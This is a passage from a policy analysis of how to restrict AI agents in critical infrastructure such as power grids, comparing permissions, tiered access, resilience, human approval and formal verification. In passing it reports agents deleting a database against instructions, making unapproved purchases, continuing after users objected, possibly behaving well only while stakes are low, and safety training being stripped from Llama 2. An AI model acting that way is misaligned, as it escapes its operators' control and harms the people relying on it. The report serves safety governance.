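The nine agencies refer operators to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which organises risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. The concept note by Sheh and Stanley proposes a version of the framework, called a profile, for critical infrastructure. The note imposes no duties and the framework is voluntary, though Montana's Right to Compute Act gives the framework some legal weight.

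| Source | May AI advise? | May AI act? | May AI perform a safety function? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Yes | Yes, within limits and preferably with a person involved | Almost certainly not if it is an LLM; otherwise unclear | No |
| Ofgem | Yes | Yes, with protection around it | Not expressly forbidden | No, but licence conditions are |
| NIST's framework | The operator decides | The operator decides | The operator decides | No, unless a law refers to it |
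| NERC's CIP standards | Yes, if its computers meet any rules that apply | The same | The same | Yes |
| IEC 62443 | Yes, if it meets the plant's security requirements | The same | The same | Only if a law or contract requires it |

Only the security agencies come close to advising against AI, and only for one kind of AI in one role. Their position resembles version 4 of the domain limit, which bars AI from safety functions, though they also prefer the human control in version 3. Ofgem's position is a flexible form of version 5, which allows AI only after assurance, and the company usually judges its own evidence.

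Little public evidence shows how well operators follow this advice, and the agencies do not require anyone to report on it. Utilities must show auditors that they comply with the CIP standards, and manufacturers can have products certified to IEC 62443, but both kinds of evidence concern only security. Even on security, NERC often lacked objective data on how thoroughly the industry had put protections in place, so it had to rely partly on professional judgement.

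Ofgem is still collecting evidence about AI. In June 2026 it asked companies how they check that their AI is safe, secure, fair and effective. The answers will help it decide whether more guidance is needed, according to SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026). Ofgem also plans a 12-month pilot in which companies can test AI under its supervision in a controlled environment. Its *AI technical sandbox* gives late autumn 2026 as the target start date, so full results are unlikely before the end of 2027.

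## What could be restricted instead of the domain?

Governments and operators could restrict what an AI system can reach, which kinds of system may be used or who may use them, instead of restricting AI by field. To compare these options, suppose a vendor offers a grid operator an AI agent built on a leading LLM. When a line is about to overload, the agent would simulate several ways of rerouting the power, pick one and operate the substation switches itself. It would also have internet access to read weather forecasts.

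### Restricting what the agent can reach and do

Stix and colleagues, who would judge AI partly by its deployment context, also want operators to restrict an AI system's affordances and permissions. An affordance is something the system can use to act on the world, such as a network connection, and a permission is an authorisation to use it. For example, an agent might be able to open a social media site but be permitted only to read posts.

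For each affordance, the operator would ask whether the task requires it, list every action it makes possible, and use permissions to block as many of the dangerous actions as possible. Permissions should grant only the access the task needs, which security engineers call least privilege. If a permission would reduce human oversight, the operator should weigh that loss against the benefit. The operator should also prepare for future systems that might persuade poorly informed staff to give them more access. The table applies these steps to the grid agent.

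| Affordance | What the agent would use it for | What else it would make possible | A suitable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live measurements | Spotting overloads | Revealing the grid's weak points to outsiders | A copy to read, with no way to send it elsewhere |
| Grid simulator | Testing switching plans | Very little, on an isolated computer | Unlimited use |
| Internet connection | Reading weather forecasts | Downloading code or contacting other agents | No connection, since a simple program can deliver the forecasts |
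| Substation switches | Carrying out plans | Causing a blackout | Only plans that engineers have already checked |

Listing every action an AI could take is harder than it sounds. OpenAI's agents, for instance, turned a server for installing software into a message board. Operators should therefore remove any affordance they don't need, even if nobody can think of a way to misuse it.

Permissions also have to work when the agent ignores them. Stix and colleagues describe an AI system that deleted an entire database although its instructions told it not to change the code. In another case, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option, and it bought something without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before taking irreversible actions. Writing the permissions into the grid agent's instructions would therefore be a weak limit. A separate program should reject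 any command that is not on the list and check the state of the grid, because a plan that was safe on Monday could cut off a town on Tuesday if a line is out for repair.

Stix and colleagues expect these limits to weaken over time, for the same reasons they doubt that limits on where AI is used would last. More advanced systems might also find ways around these limits. The approach Stix and colleagues propose would replace most limits on where AI is used, but they would still refuse to use it in a few cases, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

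### Keeping three traits apart

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes restricting the combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Systems with only one of these traits worry him least. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions by itself, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which plays Go extremely well but does nothing else. Systems with two of the traits are more useful but riskier, and people would have to work hard to manage them. He would ban building systems that fully combine all three.

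Aguirre calls the AI that remains "Tool AI" and thinks it could provide nearly everything people want. He accepts slower medical progress as a real drawback. But he argues that people could still build the more dangerous kind later, once they knew how to make it safe, whereas a disaster might be impossible to undo. He doesn't claim that tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

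The vendor's grid agent has all three traits to a considerable degree. The operator could take away its autonomy by having people make the decisions, or replace it with a narrow model. A carefully managed narrow model would satisfy Aguirre's rule, but it could still cause a blackout, as it could under version 2 of the domain limit. His proposal mainly protects against losing control of AI, and protects much less against ordinary accidents.

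Autonomy is also easy to restore. An engineer could write a short script that sends an LLM's advice straight to the switches, turning the adviser into an agent without changing the model. A rule about traits would therefore have to cover the software around the model as well as the model itself, and inspectors would have to recheck the whole system after each change.

Aguirre's line has become harder to draw as AI has advanced. He judged that people could probably manage Tool AI if it stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Leading models are now far more capable and routinely work as agents, so a government that adopted his line today would have to restrict products that companies already sell.

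### Giving the strongest models to vetted users

A domain limit would let a film studio use the most advanced models and deny them to a power company. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose nearly the reverse. They would sort AI systems into three tiers:

- Tier 1 is for learning. Anyone could use these deliberately limited models anonymously and download their weights.
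- Tier 2 is for research and development. Users of the more capable models would have to register and accept monitoring.
- Tier 3 is for the most capable models and the most consequential work. Only vetted organisations could use them, through a service that records what they do and can cut them off.

Toh and Jain list critical infrastructure as one application of Tier 3, along with defence, aviation and finance, but they do not say that every utility should qualify. They would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these four ratings indicates. A small model that controls grid equipment would therefore be in Tier 3 with the most powerful LLMs, even if a graduate student could train it on a laptop.

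The main argument for vetting is that a developer can monitor, repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Tests of the original model are a poor guide to how the altered copy will behave.

There is also a strong case for giving defenders of infrastructure access to good models. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, warned that operators were running out of time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a temporary "defender's window", in which security teams can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI sells such tools, so it has an interest in defenders using them,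 but a ban on them would still favour attackers.

That argument supports giving AI to a utility's security team, but not to its control room. Vetting can show that a grid operator is honest and has good security, but not that an AI agent will choose the right switches.

A vetted user can also lose access. Moon (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was restoring its Mythos model to selected organisations after the government agreed (*Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). A utility that had relied on such a model to run its grid would have needed a fallback until access was restored.

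Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate AI in fewer hands, that model weights leak, and that some developers would publish strong models anyway. The scheme also needs regulators who can judge a model's capabilities, and the science of doing so is young. Vetting would not be enough for models above a certain capability, which Toh and Jain would forbid anyone to build or deploy.

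### Preparing for failure

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against both domain labels and tight control over who has powerful AI. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They write that labelling a whole field "high-risk" may be a category error, because tasks within a field can differ more than the fields do. At a water company, for example, payroll and chlorine dosing carry very different risks.

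Restricting powerful models to a few organisations could also make shared failures more likely. An attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor prioritise resilience, which means acting before harm occurs in order to limit the damage. They divide the measures into four groups. The first protects society in general, for instance by supporting a free press. The second builds knowledge and expertise, including in government. The third consists of direct defences that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems and compulsory incident reports. The fourth includes promoting competition and openly available models, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Toh and Jain could support the first three groups but would object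 to open versions of the strongest models.

For individual systems, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend established engineering methods, such as designing equipment to fail safely, making actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers that halt activity when it crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading, and have made them stricter since automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in 2010.

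Resilience limits the damage from a failure, whatever the cause. Suppose large blackouts cost a country an average of $1 billion a year, and AI causes a tenth of that. A perfect ban on AI in the grid would prevent $100 million in losses a year. If the country instead restored power faster and so cut the cost of every blackout by 20%, including those caused by storms and cyberattacks, it would save $200 million. The ban would prevent more only if AI caused over a fifth of the losses.

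Resilience does less for harm that nobody can repair, since faster restoration does not help a patient who died in the first hour. It also requires time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would spread slowly in high-consequence work because of safety rules and the difficulty of testing, but Pendleton and colleagues find that AI adoption in American infrastructure is already outpacing safeguards. If that continues, the preparations may come too late unless regulators require them before operators install the AI.

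### How often do people catch the mistakes?

Experiments give reasons to doubt that requiring a person to approve each of the grid agent's actions would solve most of these problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to oversee a coding agent on six tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass did not guarantee correct code.

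Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Group or situation | Hidden defects fixed |
|---|---|
| All participants | 39% |
| Beginners | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers | 39% |
| Advanced programmers | 57% |
| First round | 28% |
| Second round, after seeing their first results | 51% |
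| Straight after a task with a visible failure | 50% |
| After a visible failure and then one correct task | 9% |

Expertise helped, but frequent use of AI agents did not. The last row suggests that a warning makes people careful only briefly, though this is based on one success in 11 tasks. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A control-room operator with 72 seconds for each recommendation, as in the earlier example, could hardly take that long.

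The participants were programmers in a laboratory, looking for faults that the researchers had made hard to see. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, which may not resemble real work. Trained dispatchers who know their grid well might do better. They might also do worse, because the participants knew that somebody would grade their code, while a dispatcher may see months of good recommendations before a bad one.

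Suppose the grid agent would cause a blackout once in 10 years without supervision. An operator who caught 39% of its dangerous plans would reduce that to about once in 16 years. The operator would have to catch 90% to reduce it to once in a century. A conventional monitor like the turbine's, which fails once in 2,000 times, would do far better wherever engineers can define the danger precisely.

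Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent makes people worse at overseeing it. After approving many harmless requests, reviewers stop reading closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they lose the skills to notice mistakes. If a developer then trains the agent on their careless approvals, the agent may learn to make more of the same mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and designing the software to slow them down at important decisions.

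Review can also take more work than a buyer expects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each system made a million decisions a year, the first would need 96,000 more reviews.

Noticing an agent's mistake doesn't help if the agent carries on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines reported incidents and finds that in 25 of 42 failed attempts to intervene with less autonomous agents, the agent continued or went further after the user objected. Reported incidents can't show how often agents obey, but they are a good reason to give the operator a way to cut off an agent's commands without its cooperation.

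In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call a human overseer of essential infrastructure a fallible bottleneck, because the protection can be no more reliable than the person. Shutdown switches and regulations are fallible too, and small risks add up over time. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3% over 30 years and 63% over 1,000.

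Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask whether humanity will survive for thousands of years. A utility choosing equipment for the next 30 years could reasonably accept a risk that would be far too high over thousands. Their argument also applies to protection without AI, so it doesn't show that a grid would be safer if people made all the decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject requiring a person to approve every action because they expect that the person will start approving actions without checking them, or that a competitor with less supervision will win the business. They would rather have people monitor the system and step in when something unusual happens. In the grid operator's case, a simulator separate from the agent could test every plan and send only the doubtful ones to a person, with the reason for the doubt. This would make some hidden mistakes visible, and participants in Dissanayake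 and colleagues' study found visible mistakes much more easily than hidden ones.

### Can an agent earn a promotion?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give AI consequential work only after it has done less critical work reliably, just as an employer would not put a new recruit in charge of a national grid. In their example, a user tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a more important job.

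This would catch an AI system that is careless or takes orders too literally, but not necessarily one that behaves well only while the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem that developers can detect with tests, including tests that use AI.

Research on training is mixed on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to almost zero on one test that put the AI itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AI also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not.

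Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic, writing in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible. Good behaviour can spread to new situations, but a good record does not show that it has, especially if the developer trained the model on situations like those in the record. A sales agent that has never lied to a customer may be honest, or it may have learned only what to say to customers. To tell which, an examiner would need to know how the developer trained it and test it in settings that look quite different from sales.

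Even a track record in the right field can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on doctors' diagnoses.

The most convincing way to give an AI more authority is therefore to do so within the same job. The grid agent could begin by making plans that nobody carries out, so engineers could compare them with what the operators did. It could then advise operators, and later carry out a few reversible plans by itself. Swissgrid's autopilot similarly recommended reserve power before it began activating it.

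Suppose the agent makes 10 plans a day. After 300 days without a dangerous one, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 is dangerous. That might be good enough for an adviser, but a rate just below that limit would still mean more than three dangerous plans a year. The 300 days might also include no serious emergency. And if the vendor replaced the underlying model, much of the evidence would no longer apply.

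### Letting AI build the system but not run it

An operator could use AI to design its control software and then run the finished program without any AI in it. Engineers could test a fixed program thoroughly, and a strange email or a model update would not change its behaviour.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed how AI could also supply much of the evidence. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after finding and fixing bugs. By comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. A separate program can check each step of Claude's proofs, so nobody has to trust its reasoning.

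A proof is a good answer to the worry that AI might plant a hidden flaw in a pump controller, but only if it rules out that kind of flaw. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V computer chips, can't crash with a memory error. It covers programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. A controller with this kind of proof could still add ten times too much chlorine.

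Engineers would have to specify a safe dose before anyone could prove that the controller never exceeds it. They might get this wrong, and a proof about software cannot show that a sensor is accurate or that a valve will close. This kind of proof also does not help with the agent itself, because nobody can yet completely specify good judgement in an emergency.

For the grid, AI could search millions of switching plans in advance and produce a shortlist for engineers to check, much like the one TenneT's operators use. It could also write a simple program that chooses among the plans. The operator would lose the agent's ability to respond to unforeseen situations, which is the main reason to want an LLM in the control room.

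Supporters of very different policies could agree on using AI to help secure software. Aguirre wants a national effort, aided by AI, to rewrite software in a form that people can prove secure. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend formal verification, including for code that AI writes.

### What each approach would allow in the control room

The table shows how each approach would treat the vendor's agent if the grid operator used that approach alone.

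| Approach | What the agent could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on affordances and permissions | Simulate freely and carry out plans that engineers have checked | It uses a checked plan at the wrong moment |
| Aguirre's limit on combined traits | Advise, while people decide | A narrow model that replaces it causes a blackout |
| Tiered access | Operate the switches, if the operator passes the vetting | It makes a bad decision for a trustworthy user |
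| Resilience | Operate the switches within automatic limits, after doing well in less critical work | A blackout happens but ends sooner |
| Human approval | Propose plans | The operator misses a subtle mistake |
| Promotion within the job | Make plans that nobody carries out, and more later | An emergency is unlike anything in its record |
| AI in design only | Nothing while the grid is running | The grid changes and the finished program is out of date |

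Tiered access and Aguirre's proposal differ most. Toh and Jain would class the agent as Tier 3 because it acts for long periods with delegated authority, but would let a vetted operator use it. Aguirre would object to it no matter how carefully the operator was vetted.

Most of the approaches can be combined. Suppose again that the agent alone would cause a blackout once in 10 years. If the list of checked plans blocked nine in ten of its dangerous commands, a blackout would happen once in 100 years. If an operator then caught 39% of the rest, it would happen about once in 164 years. But the commands that got past the list would probably be the ones that looked most reasonable. If the operator caught only 10% of those, a blackout would happen about once in 111 years, and nearly all of the protection would come from the list.
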